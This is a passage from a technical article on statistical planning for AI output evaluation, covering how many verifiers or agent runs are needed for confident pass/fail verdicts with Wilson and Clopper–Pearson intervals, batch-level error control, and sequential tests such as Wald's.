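The observed share varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the share to exceed the cutoff 80% of the time, p has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution is above the point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. Call this number z_β. It sets the resolution probability, which is the chance that the panel reaches a verdict. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. The margin, δ, between p and τ has to cover both distances:

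δ = z · √( τ(1 − τ) / n ) + z_β · √( p(1 − p) / n )

Solving for n gives the planning formula:

n = [ ( z · √(τ(1 − τ)) + z_β · √(p(1 − p)) ) / δ ]²

If p is below τ, the same argument in reverse gives the same formula. Setting z_β to 0 gives the even-chance number.

This is a standard formula in quality control. In an example from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a production line normally makes 10% defective items. Its manager wants a 90% chance of noticing if the rate rises to 20%, and at most a 5% chance of stopping the line when the rate hasn't risen. He uses a one-sided test, so z is 1.645, and the formula gives 102 items. Software packages list the same calculation as a score test, the test that matches the Wilson interval. Stata's *power oneproportion* also offers a Wald version. To tell a proportion of 0.5 from one of 0.3 with 80% power, the score version needs 44 observations and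 the Wald version needs 50.

For the medical benchmark, the planning formula gives about 790 items for an 80% chance of a verdict and about 1,090 for a 90% chance, so a team that wrote only 350 might well end up without a verdict. These numbers hold only if the new items resemble the old ones. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 79.2% on questions about authority to prescribe subsidised medicines and at least 92.3% in each of the other four areas, so a different mix of questions would change its accuracy. The team must also fix the number of items in advance, and Epstein acknowledges that his rule sets no maximum.

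### How many verifiers one output needs

In the rest of this section, each unit is a verifier judging a single output. The table applies the planning formula to a 95% Wilson interval. The last column gives the exact chance of a verdict with the number of verifiers in the 80% column, calculated by summing binomial probabilities.

| Threshold τ | Failure probability p | Margin δ | n for 50% chance | n for 80% chance | n for 90% chance | Exact chance at the 80% size |
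|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 11 | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 25 | 47 | 62 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 97 | 194 | 259 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 385 | 783 | 1,047 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 | about 9,600 | about 19,600 | about 26,300 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 203 | about 330 | 409 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 73 | 185 | 264 | 76% |

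At a threshold of 0.5 the table is symmetric, so an output with p = 0.3 needs as many verifiers to pass as one with p = 0.7 needs to fail. About ten verifiers are enough for an output that 90% of the population would fail. An output that 60% would fail needs 194, and one that 51% would fail needs about 19,600, which is too many to recruit for a single answer. The confidence level matters much less than the margin between p and the threshold. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number needed for p = 0.7 from 47 to 71.

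A team with a fixed panel size can solve the formula for the smallest margin its panel can resolve. Thirty verifiers have at least an 80% chance of resolving an output if its failure probability is at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. The chance is lower for probabilities in between.

At a threshold of 0.05, the margin for a passing output is small because its rejection rate can be at most 0.05 below the threshold. Even an output that only 2% of verifiers would reject needs about 330 of them for an 80% chance of passing. The minimum of 73 verifiers given in the previous section is enough only if every one of them passes the output.

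### Checking the formula exactly

The formula relies on a normal approximation, while real votes come in whole numbers. To check the row for p = 0.7, take the panel of 47 and find how many failures put the whole Wilson interval above 0.5. The cutoff share is 0.5 + 1.96 × √(0.25/47), or 0.643, which is 30.2 votes out of 47. The panel therefore needs at least 31 failures. The exact resolution probability is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 31 to 47 failures:

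P(31 or more failures) = Σ C(47, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(47 − k), for k = 31 to 47

This comes to 78.0%. (Strictly, the chance of 16 or fewer failures belongs in the sum too, because the panel would then pass the output, but it is negligible here.) The formula promised 80%, so it is close but slightly optimistic. Nearby panel sizes give a less orderly picture:

| Verifiers | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 |
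|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures needed for a fail | 28 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Chance of a verdict when p = 0.7 | 81% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 78% | 84% |

A panel of 45 is less likely to reach a verdict than a panel of 43. Each of the two extra verifiers raises the number of failures needed by one, but may not add a failure. The 46th verifier leaves the requirement at 30, so the chance of a verdict rises. SAS, a statistics software company, calls this pattern a sawtooth and attributes it to the test's actual error rate, which can't exactly match the allowed rate because the test uses whole-number counts. When adding an observation makes the test stricter, the stricter requirement can lower the chance of a verdict more than the extra data raises it.

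The smallest panel that reaches an 80% chance of a verdict has 43 verifiers, but adding two more would lower that chance. Stata repeats Chernick and Liu's recommendation to take the smallest size after which the chance no longer dips below the target. Here that size is 48. For very small panels, the exact sum should replace the formula. If p is 0.9, ten verifiers reach a verdict 74% of the time, but eleven do so 91% of the time.

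A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, also found that a cancer trial planned with the approximation can accept a treatment even though the final interval still contains the success rate the trial was meant to rule out. His tables use the exact binomial distribution instead. *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, by Krishnamoorthy and Peng, tabulates the sample sizes that give 80% power for the exact test and for the score test.

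Clopper–Pearson intervals need somewhat larger panels than Wilson intervals because they take about half a vote more to exclude the threshold. Each extra verifier adds δ to the expected surplus of failures over what the threshold predicts, but it also raises the surplus needed for a verdict by about δ/2. The net gain is about δ/2 votes per verifier, so gaining the extra half vote takes about 1/δ more verifiers. NIST gives the same addition as a continuity correction, which raises the manager's sample from 102 items to 112. For p = 0.7, the addition raises the panel from 47 verifiers to 52, and the exact chance of a verdict with 52 is 81%. For p = 0.51, it adds only 100 verifiers to 19,600.

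The addition is less reliable when the threshold is near 0 or 1, where the binomial distribution is lopsided. *HealthCraft* (2026), a test environment for AI agents in emergency medicine, instead uses Wilson intervals for samples of around 200 because they are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson.

### Outputs exactly at the threshold

As the margin shrinks towards zero, the number of verifiers given by the planning formula grows without limit. If exactly half the population would fail an output and the threshold is 0.5, no panel is large enough. Here p equals τ, so the interval contains the threshold whenever it contains p. With 95% coverage, about 95% of panels are therefore inconclusive, whatever their size.

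If p equals the threshold of 0.5, the exact probability of an inconclusive result with the Wilson interval is 98% for a panel of ten, 96% for 47 and 95% for 194. Even a panel of a million would be inconclusive about 95% of the time, because its interval would be extremely narrow but would usually still contain 0.5. Of the few panels that reach a verdict, half would fail the output and half would pass it. Stata's figures for the exact test are similar at a threshold of 0.3. With samples of 45 to 60, only 2.6% to 4.4% would reach a verdict if p equalled the threshold.

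Larger panels narrow the range of failure probabilities that are hard to resolve. With 100 verifiers and a threshold of 0.5, the chance of a verdict is below 80% for outputs with p between about 0.36 and 0.64. With 1,000 verifiers, that range shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.54. It never disappears, so a team that keeps adding verifiers until every output has a verdict cannot limit how many it will need. Similarly, if GPT-6 Astra Pro's true accuracy on the medical benchmark is 95%, writing more items will probably never produce a verdict.

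### Planning for a narrow interval instead

Many teams choose a sample size large enough to estimate a proportion to within ±ε. The usual calculation assumes p = 0.5, where the interval is widest, and gives n = 0.96/ε² at 95% confidence. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* uses this formula to decide how many trials to run. Applied to verifiers, the formula gives 97 verifiers for an interval of ±0.10 and 385 for ±0.05.

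These numbers also appear in the 50% column of the table, for p = 0.6 and p = 0.55, because at a threshold of 0.5 the width formula is the even-chance formula with ε in place of δ. A panel of 97 will resolve an output with p = 0.6 a little under half the time, and one with p = 0.55 only about 15% of the time. If p is 0.9, though, 97 verifiers are almost ten times as many as necessary. The verdict depends on whether the interval contains the threshold, not on the interval's width alone.

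Classifying an output is a test against a threshold, so the number of verifiers should be planned for that test. Planning by interval width makes sense when a team wants to report an estimate, such as the share of radiologists who would reject a draft report. *Planning Study Size Based on Precision Rather Than Power* (2018) objects that power calculations tie the size of a study to hypothesis testing, and offers formulas based on the desired width of the interval. Metcalfe also points out that a planner who uses width and wants the interval to exclude some value still has to name that value and guess where the interval will be centred.

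Planning by width can also produce an interval wider than planned. *Calculation of sample size guaranteeing the required width* (2018) shows that a sample size based on the expected width gives an interval that narrow only about half the time. The exception is a plan based on p = 0.5, because the interval is widest there and any other result makes it narrower.

### From the choices to a number

The steps below use an example threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.2, so the user requires a verdict for any output that at least 70% or at most 30% of the population would fail.

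1. Choose the interval method. Wilson gives smaller panels. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice if the limit on wrong verdicts has to hold for every single output.
2. Choose the confidence level, which fixes z (1.96 for 95%).
3. Write down the threshold and the tolerance, then find the failure probabilities at that distance on either side. At a threshold of 0.5, both sides need the same number. At other thresholds, calculate both and keep the larger. With a threshold of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.03, an output with p = 0.02 needs about 330 verifiers but one with p = 0.08 needs 478.
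4. Choose the resolution probability for outputs at the edge of the tolerance and look up z_β, which is 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. Outputs further from the threshold will generally do better than this.
5. Put these values into the planning formula, with the tolerance as δ, and round up. At 95% confidence and 80% resolution probability, the example gives 47. For Clopper–Pearson, add 1/δ to get 52.
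6. Check that size and the next ten or so with exact binomial sums, and move up until the chance of a verdict stays at or above the target. In the example, the final number is 48 verifiers for Wilson and 54 for Clopper–Pearson.
7. Record n and the threshold before anyone votes, and collect all n votes before calculating the interval.

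## DICES: how many outputs in a batch stay inconclusive

A team checking AI outputs usually has a batch of hundreds or thousands and assigns the same number of verifiers, n, to each output. The inconclusive share is the fraction of the batch left without a verdict. It depends on n and on how the failure probabilities are spread across the batch.

### The conversations and their raters

Measuring that spread takes many votes on each of many outputs, and few datasets have them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one that does. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. One part has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, all judged by the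 same 123 American raters. The researchers removed 19 of them for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 votes per conversation.

Each rater in the smaller part answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the rating unsafe. A rating with no "yes" but at least one "unsure" counted as unsure. If we treat an unsafe rating as a fail, p is the chance that a rater from this population would answer "yes" at least once. Of the 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

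The unsure ratings need a rule before anyone counts votes. With 104 verifiers, a threshold of 0.5 and a 95% Wilson interval, a conversation fails if 62 or more verifiers fail it and passes if 42 or fewer do. Suppose 58 verifiers called a conversation unsafe and six were unsure. The conversation would be inconclusive if unsure ratings counted as passes, but it would fail if they counted as fails.

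The raters disagreed a great deal, even after the removals. Their majority also differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the 350 conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. A threshold below 0.5 would make the crowd's verdicts stricter and might remove some of these disagreements, but the experts also write the rating guidelines, so they are a different population of verifiers.

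Aroyo and colleagues report the overall unsafe rate but not how it varies between conversations, and the overall rate barely constrains the inconclusive share. If a third of the conversations had unanimous unsafe ratings and the rest had no unsafe ratings, every conversation would get a verdict. At the other extreme, if about 80% had 43 unsafe ratings each and the rest had none, 80% would be inconclusive. The researchers released the individual ratings, so anyone can count the inconclusive conversations. They left the ideal number of raters per conversation to future work.

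Even an exact count of inconclusive outputs in DICES would not apply to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers chose adversarial conversations and balanced the sample between safe and unsafe labels. In ordinary use, far more replies would be harmless, with failure probabilities close to zero. The conversations also come from an older corpus, collected for LaMDA, a Google chatbot described in 2022.

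### When every count is equally likely

The simplest assumption about a batch is that its failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Averaging the binomial formula over all values of p then gives the same answer for every k:

P(k failures) = ∫ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) dp = 1 / (n + 1)

We can see why by treating each verifier as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and failing the output if the number is below p. Since p is also a random number between 0 and 1, there are n + 1 random numbers in all, and p is equally likely to have any rank among them, from smallest to largest. The number of verifiers that draw below p and fail the output is therefore equally likely to be any value from 0 to n.

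So the inconclusive share is the number of counts that leave the threshold inside the interval, divided by n + 1. With a threshold of 0.5 and a 95% Wilson interval:

- ten verifiers leave the counts from 2 to 8 unresolved, which is 7 of 11, or 64% of outputs;
- 25 verifiers leave the counts from 8 to 17 unresolved, which is 10 of 26, or 38%;
- 100 verifiers leave the counts from 41 to 59 unresolved, which is 19 of 101, or 19%.

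For other spreads there is an approximation that works well for large panels. An output is inconclusive if its observed failure rate is within z · √(τ(1 − τ)/n) of the threshold, so the unresolved band is twice that wide. Multiplying the width of the band by the density of outputs at the threshold, written f(τ), gives the share of outputs inside it:

inconclusive share ≈ 2z · √( τ(1 − τ) / n ) · f(τ)

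For an even spread, f(τ) is 1, so at a threshold of 0.5 the formula becomes 1.96/√n. This gives 62%, 39% and 20% for the three panels above, close to the exact figures. Some outputs with p inside the band get a verdict and some with p outside it don't, but these roughly cancel if the density is fairly flat around the threshold.

Halving the inconclusive share takes about four times as many verifiers, because n is under a square root. An evenly spread batch has 19% of its outputs unresolved with 100 verifiers per output and 10% with 400. Reducing that to 5% takes about 1,540.

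### Clear batches and disputed batches

Failure probabilities in real batches are rarely spread evenly. If the task is clear, most outputs will have a failure probability near 0 or 1, while a batch of borderline cases will cluster around the threshold. A Beta(a, a) distribution can describe either kind of batch. It is symmetric around 0.5, with most of its weight near 0 and 1 if a is below 1, and in the middle if a is above 1. The table gives the exact share of inconclusive outputs for four of these distributions, with a threshold of 0.5 and a 95% Wilson interval.

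| Spread of p over the batch | Density at 0.5 | n = 10 | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1): nearly all clear | 0.18 | 15% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): mostly clear | 0.64 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| Beta(1, 1): even | 1.00 | 64% | 38% | 19% | 10% |
| Beta(10, 10): mostly disputed | 3.52 | 94% | 82% | 56% | 33% |

In the first row, three quarters of the outputs have a failure probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, and ten verifiers resolve most of the batch. In the last row, more than nine in ten outputs have a failure probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and even 400 verifiers leave a third of them unresolved. The difference between these two rows affects how many outputs stay unresolved more than a 40-fold increase in verifiers does.

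A team can run a pilot to estimate where its own batch falls in this table. If 25 verifiers per output leave 40% of a pilot batch inconclusive, 100 verifiers should leave about 20%. This estimate is too low for a batch clustered at the threshold, where the inconclusive share falls more slowly at first, as the last row shows. Plotting the failure rates from small panels is a poor substitute, because chance spreads them out. If every output in a batch had p = 0.5, panels of ten would still give failure rates mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, so the outputs would seem to differ in p.

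### Forty votes on each of fifty cases

The closest published figure to an inconclusive share comes from Lago, Castellana and Nemše's *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026). They work at GenLayer Labs, which develops a system that uses panels of this kind. They wrote 50 yes-or-no cases, such as payment disputes, insurance claims and content moderation decisions, and had language models vote on them in 40 rounds. In each round, they drew one of 21 model configurations at random and had it judge all 50 cases. They counted the 17 malformed or missing responses, out of 2,000, as rejections.

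Three of the 50 intervals (6%) contained the threshold of 0.5, so those cases stayed inconclusive. These were Clopper–Pearson intervals at a 99.875% confidence level, which are much wider than 95% intervals, so 95% intervals would leave at most three cases inconclusive. On 44 cases, at most one of the 40 votes dissented. The batch resembles the first row of the table, but the researchers chose its makeup, writing 37 cases to have a clear answer and 13 to be ambiguous. The 6% therefore can't serve as an estimate for another workload.

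The researchers also applied a stricter test, which a case passed only if its interval excluded the threshold and a future panel of a stated size would reach the same majority at least 99% of the time, for every value of p in the interval. Forty-six cases passed for future panels of 47 verifiers, but none passed for panels of seven, not even the unanimous cases. At this confidence level, 40 matching votes show only that at least 83% of the population would vote that way. If exactly 83% would, a panel of seven would reach the opposite majority nearly 2% of the time.

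Nine of the 13 ambiguous cases passed the test for panels of 47. If their ambiguity was real, the models agreed on answers that the facts did not settle. A low inconclusive share can therefore come from a shared tendency among the verifiers as well as from clear cases.

A simulation in the same paper uses a batch with many close calls. The table shows how the outputs in that batch are distributed by the probability that a verifier accepts them.

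| Acceptance probability | 0.30 or 0.70 | 0.40 or 0.60 | 0.46 or 0.54 | 0.49 or 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

Lago and colleagues asked what share of outputs a panel of up to 301 verifiers would classify the same way as the population's majority at least 95% of the time. The true share is 70%. Outputs with population vote shares of 0.46 and 0.54 just miss the 95% threshold, because a panel of 301 gets them wrong about 8% of the time, and those at 0.49 and 0.51 fall far short of it. The researchers then tested whether an experiment could establish that the share was at least 60%. With 500 outputs and 1,500 votes on each, it succeeded in none of 2,000 simulated experiments when votes on different outputs were independent, and in about 10% when the same verifiers' votes were strongly linked across outputs. It took 2,000 outputs with 3,000 votes each,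 six million in total, to succeed about 95% of the time.

Their test is more demanding than the three-way rule because it draws a conclusion about the whole source of outputs. But even the three-way rule, with a 95% Wilson interval, would leave 46% of the batch inconclusive with 100 verifiers per output and 19% with 1,500. Almost all of that 19% would be outputs at 0.49 and 0.51, which have a margin of 0.01 and need nearly 20,000 verifiers each.

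### Moving the threshold to where outputs are rare

By the approximate formula, setting the threshold at a failure probability that few outputs are close to should reduce the inconclusive share without adding verifiers. For example, suppose most outputs in a batch are good, and their failure probabilities follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1 and in which higher values are steadily rarer. With 100 verifiers, a threshold of 0.1 leaves 42% of the batch inconclusive, but a threshold of 0.5 leaves only 1%.

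The higher threshold also lets through an output that 35% of verifiers would reject. The saving doesn't help a user who wanted to stop such outputs. The density of outputs is a good reason to choose between two thresholds only if the user would accept either, for instance when nobody strongly prefers 0.2 or 0.3. The evidence should come from an earlier batch, and the user should choose before anyone votes on the current one.

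Choosing the threshold after the vote does less statistical damage than one might expect. A verdict is wrong only if the interval misses p, and whether it does has nothing to do with the threshold. With an interval that guarantees 95% coverage, the chance of a wrong verdict on an output is therefore at most 5% even if the user picks the threshold last. (With a threshold fixed in advance, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 2.5%, because only one end of the interval can cause the error.)

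Someone who has seen the votes can pass almost any output by raising the threshold above its interval, or fail it by lowering the threshold below it. Each verdict would be true at the threshold used, but it would mean less because the output wouldn't have been held to a standard set before the votes were seen. Epstein's late change of threshold was harmless only because the verdict was the same at both values.

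### More outputs or more verifiers per output

A team with a fixed number of votes can assign many verifiers to a few outputs or a few verifiers to many outputs. Much of the published advice favours covering many outputs, but that advice is for evaluating models, not for classifying individual outputs.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to spend a labeling budget when comparing two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. Crowdworkers provide noisy labels for the test set, and the classifier that matches more of them wins. The budget could buy, for example, one label for each of 3,000 items or three labels for each of 1,000, with the majority deciding each item's label. Dorner and Hardt proved that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. A numerical search over nearly five billion configurations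 with smaller budgets found no exception.

Collecting three labels per item improves the comparison between classifiers less than labeling three times as many items. If a single label is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, which makes the measured gap between the classifiers about 1.4 times as large. Tripling the number of items shrinks the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. In the basic model, a majority of three never increases the gap by more than a factor of 1.5, so labeling more items is always better.

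The theorem assumes that unlabelled items are easy to get and that labelling errors don't favour the worse classifier, which could happen if that classifier had trained on part of the test set. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the advice with real ratings. Repeated evaluations ranked systems more consistently when n documents got one rating each than when half as many got two each.

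Work on subjective tasks points the other way. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024, final version 2026), Homan, Korn and colleagues fitted simulations to datasets of human ratings and compared a model that reproduced the human responses with a slightly distorted one. They found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. For the average error against the human mean, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each, and it could be worth spending a fixed budget on fewer items with as many as 100 raters each. For a measure that counts only which model is closer on each item, more items were better, because extra ratings rarely change the result for an item. In *Forest vs Tree* (2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues reached a similar view for categorical ratings. In every dataset they tested, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer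 could be enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct label, which is the label most of the crowd would give, and score classifiers by how often they match it. Homan and colleagues assume that a model should reproduce the whole spread of human responses, and a single rating gives almost no information about that spread.

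Pandita and colleagues, from the same research group, later resampled the 350 conversations in DICES to find the fewest ratings needed to distinguish a perfect imitation of the raters from a copy with 30% of its responses scrambled. Accuracy against the most common label required 5,000 ratings, at 40 per conversation. Average error required 1,000 ratings, at 100 per conversation, so ten conversations were enough. This partly answers the question that Aroyo and colleagues left open, but only for comparing models.

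Collecting one vote per output doesn't work when each output needs its own verdict. In Dorner and Hardt's comparison, a mistaken label on one item is harmless because mistakes average out over thousands of items. But a verdict on one output depends only on the votes for that output, so votes on other outputs don't narrow its interval. One vote on each of a thousand outputs would give a good estimate of the overall failure rate but wouldn't produce a verdict on any of them.

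Small panels still make sense if the user wants as many verdicts as possible and doesn't mind which outputs get them. With 1,000 votes and an evenly spread batch, panels of six could judge 166 outputs and resolve about 47, while panels of 100 could judge ten and resolve about eight. But the 47 would mostly be uncontroversial outputs. A team that must decide on particular outputs needs a large enough panel for each.

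### Wrong verdicts across a batch

A small chance of error on each output adds up over a batch. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, proves that the error allowance limits the chance of a wrong pass in a single test scenario. Clopper–Pearson intervals at 95% confidence limit the chance of a wrong verdict to 2.5% per output, so a team that judged all 350 DICES conversations should expect fewer than nine wrong verdicts, and one that judged 1,000 outputs should expect at most 25.

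Most batches would produce far fewer wrong verdicts, because only outputs close to the threshold come near the limit. In an evenly spread batch of 1,000 outputs with 100 verifiers each, the 95% Wilson interval gives about 810 verdicts, about one of them wrong. In the mostly disputed batch from the earlier table, it gives about 440 verdicts, about four of them wrong.

These limits apply to wrong verdicts as a share of all outputs judged. As a share of verdicts issued, errors can be much more common. Suppose all 1,000 outputs have p = 0.49, so the right verdict is always a pass. With 100 verifiers, about 62 outputs would get a verdict, and about 18 of those would be wrongly failed. That is nearly 30% of the verdicts but less than 2% of the outputs. When a very high share of a batch is inconclusive, its few verdicts deserve less trust than usual.

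The expected number of wrong verdicts is the same whether each output has its own panel or one panel judges every output, as in the smaller part of DICES. The actual number varies more with a shared panel, because unusually strict raters raise the fail count on every conversation. Analyses that ignore this added variation overstate their evidence. In one comparison of models on DICES, Pandita and colleagues got a p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the models were equally good) of 0.019 when they drew a new set of raters for each conversation, but 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout.

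Some users may want to be 95% sure that a batch contains no wrong verdicts, rather than just a low expected number. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of outputs, so each of 1,000 outputs gets an interval at 99.995% confidence. This works even if one panel judges the whole batch. Lago and colleagues use a version of it and a milder alternative that tolerates a few wrong intervals. If each interval has at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong, then on average at most 0.25% of the intervals in a batch are wrong. The share of wrong intervals can exceed 5%, which is 20 times 0.25%, in at most one batch in 20. So the user can be 95% sure that at least 95% of the intervals are right, however large the batch.

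The table applies the planning formula to an output with p = 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 and an 80% chance of a verdict.

| What the user limits to 5% | Confidence level of each interval | Verifiers per output |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that one output's interval misses | 95% | 47 |
| The chance that more than 5% of a batch's intervals miss | 99.75% | 90 |
| The chance of any miss in 50 outputs | 99.9% | 104 |
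| The chance of any miss in 350 outputs | 99.986% | 131 |
| The chance of any miss in 1,000 outputs | 99.995% | 146 |

The full correction for 1,000 outputs triples the panel. Going from one output to 50 adds 57 verifiers, and going from 50 to 1,000 adds only 42 more. These figures use Wilson intervals, but a guarantee this strict should use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which require about five more verifiers in each row.

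If no more verifiers can be added, the correction leaves more outputs inconclusive. In an evenly spread batch of 1,000 with 100 verifiers per output, it raises the inconclusive share from 19% to 41%. About 220 outputs would lose their verdicts to prevent roughly one wrong one, which is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does far more harm than an inconclusive output.

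## AgentAssay: three verdicts and stopping early

Every panel so far has had a fixed size, so an output that almost everyone would reject gets as many votes as one that splits the population. A team could save votes by stopping once the answer is clear, but the usual confidence intervals don't account for repeatedly checking the count as votes come in. *AgentAssay*, Varun Pratap Bhardwaj's framework for testing AI agents, offers both a three-verdict rule for a fixed number of trials and a sequential test that can stop early.

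### Three verdicts on an agent's runs

An AI agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. AgentAssay therefore runs the agent repeatedly on one scenario, such as sending a customer's complaint to the right department, and an evaluator passes or fails each run. Here n is the number of runs, not verifiers, and the unknown is the agent's pass rate on that scenario. The user sets a required pass rate, and the framework applies the three-way rule with a 95% Wilson interval, except that an interval above the required rate now means a pass.

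In Bhardwaj's example, the agent is required to succeed in 85% of its runs and succeeds in 90%. The lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, and the agent passes. With only 50 runs, an agent needs at least 48 successes to pass, and one with a true success rate of 90% gets that many about 11% of the time.

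AgentAssay proves that the probability of a false pass is at most α, which is 5% for a 95% interval. The proof uses the same coverage argument that limits a panel's wrong verdicts. If the agent's true pass rate is below the requirement, a pass means the interval has missed the true rate. The proof assumes independent runs and a constant pass rate. Bhardwaj warns that real runs may break these assumptions, for example if a provider returns stored responses to repeated inputs or updates the model during the test.

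The framework mainly uses the Wilson interval, but the full proof uses Clopper–Pearson because Wilson's coverage can fall below 95%. The two methods disagree on the 200-run result in Bhardwaj's example. An agent with a true pass rate of exactly 85% would pass at least 180 of 200 runs 2.55% of the time. Clopper–Pearson allows only 2.5% at each end, so it would leave the result inconclusive.

### What the experiments measured

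Bhardwaj tried the framework on five language models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and coding), in 7,605 runs that cost $227. He used the first 5,250 runs, 50 at a time, to check that the software recorded what the agents did and calculated the intervals. He used the rest to compare ways of checking whether an agent had got worse, with 25 repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and task. The fixed test used 100 runs per check, while the sequential test stopped after 22, which is 78% fewer.

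That saving is close to a best case, because every agent passed every run. Each success moves the sequential test towards a pass by the same amount, so every check stopped at the same point and the reported standard deviation is zero. An agent that sometimes failed would usually have needed more runs. AgentAssay also presents the experiments as confirming the limit on wrong verdicts, but experiments with agents that never fail can't measure how often a bad agent passes. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

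AgentAssay also reports a saving of 100% for a version of the system that analyses recordings of earlier runs. This figure leaves out the cost of those earlier runs.

### Checking the interval after every vote

The simplest way to stop early, adding verifiers until the three-way rule gives a verdict, breaks the error guarantee. The 95% coverage applies to one interval from a panel whose size doesn't depend on the votes. Each time the team recomputes the interval, there is another chance that it will miss the true value. If that produces a wrong verdict, the team stops before more votes can correct it.

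Suppose exactly half the population would fail an output and the threshold is 0.5. A fixed panel of 20 with a 95% Wilson interval has a 4% chance of reaching a verdict. A team that calculates the interval after every vote has a 22% chance of reaching one within 20 votes. More than half of these verdicts come at the fourth vote, when the first four verifiers happen to agree.

The problem is well known in medicine. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance that a trial of two equally good treatments will produce at least one significant difference if researchers test at the 5% level at equally spaced points:

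| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

These figures are for normally distributed measurements, but other types of data give broadly similar results. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, credits matching figures to Armitage and colleagues in 1969. In a simulation of school trials in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 37.6% of trials with 100 looks produced false positives.

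Stopping only when there seems to be enough data doesn't solve the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on testing website changes, simulated users who stopped at a significant result only if a sample-size calculator also showed they had enough observations. Their error rate was still more than double the intended level after 10,000 observations.

A false alarm at the threshold can be either a pass or a fail, so for an output just below a threshold of 0.5, the chance of a wrong fail is about half the figure in the table. With no limit on the number of verifiers, such an output always gets a verdict eventually, and that verdict is wrong almost half the time. A fixed panel with a Clopper–Pearson interval would limit wrong fails to 2.5%.

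A team that wants only a few looks can plan a stricter threshold for each one. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson kept the overall error at 5% across ten looks by testing at the 1.07% level each time. A panel would therefore use a 98.93% interval at each look, which is about 30% wider than a 95% interval.

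### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test designed for checking after every observation, the sequential probability ratio test. The user chooses a failure probability p₀ below the threshold, at which the output should pass, and a failure probability p₁ above it, at which the output should fail. The user also chooses α, the allowed chance of failing an output at p₀, and β, the allowed chance of passing an output at p₁. The test then works as follows:

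1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. Ask one verifier. If the vote is a fail, multiply the ratio by p₁/p₀. If it is a pass, multiply by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).
3. If the ratio has reached (1 − β)/α or more, stop and fail the output.
4. If it has dropped to β/(1 − α) or less, stop and pass the output.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The ratio is the probability of the votes so far if p were p₁, divided by their probability if p were p₀. A ratio of 10 means the votes would be ten times as probable under p₁ as under p₀.

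If the threshold is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1, then p₀ is 0.4 and p₁ is 0.6. Each fail vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5, and each pass vote multiplies it by 2/3. With an allowed error of 2.5% each way, the test stops when the ratio reaches 39 or 1/39. A fail and a pass cancel out, so only the size of one side's lead matters. A lead of nine fails gives a ratio of 38.4, just short of the boundary, and a lead of ten crosses it.

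Looking after every vote does no harm here. If p is 0.4, the average effect of the next vote is to multiply the ratio by

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1

so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 39 chance of ever reaching 39, however long the game lasts. This limits the chance of wrongly failing the output to 2.6%, even before we take into account that the test may stop with a pass first.

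A fixed panel that decides by majority needs about 93 verifiers for the same error limits. Wald's approximations give the average for the sequential test:

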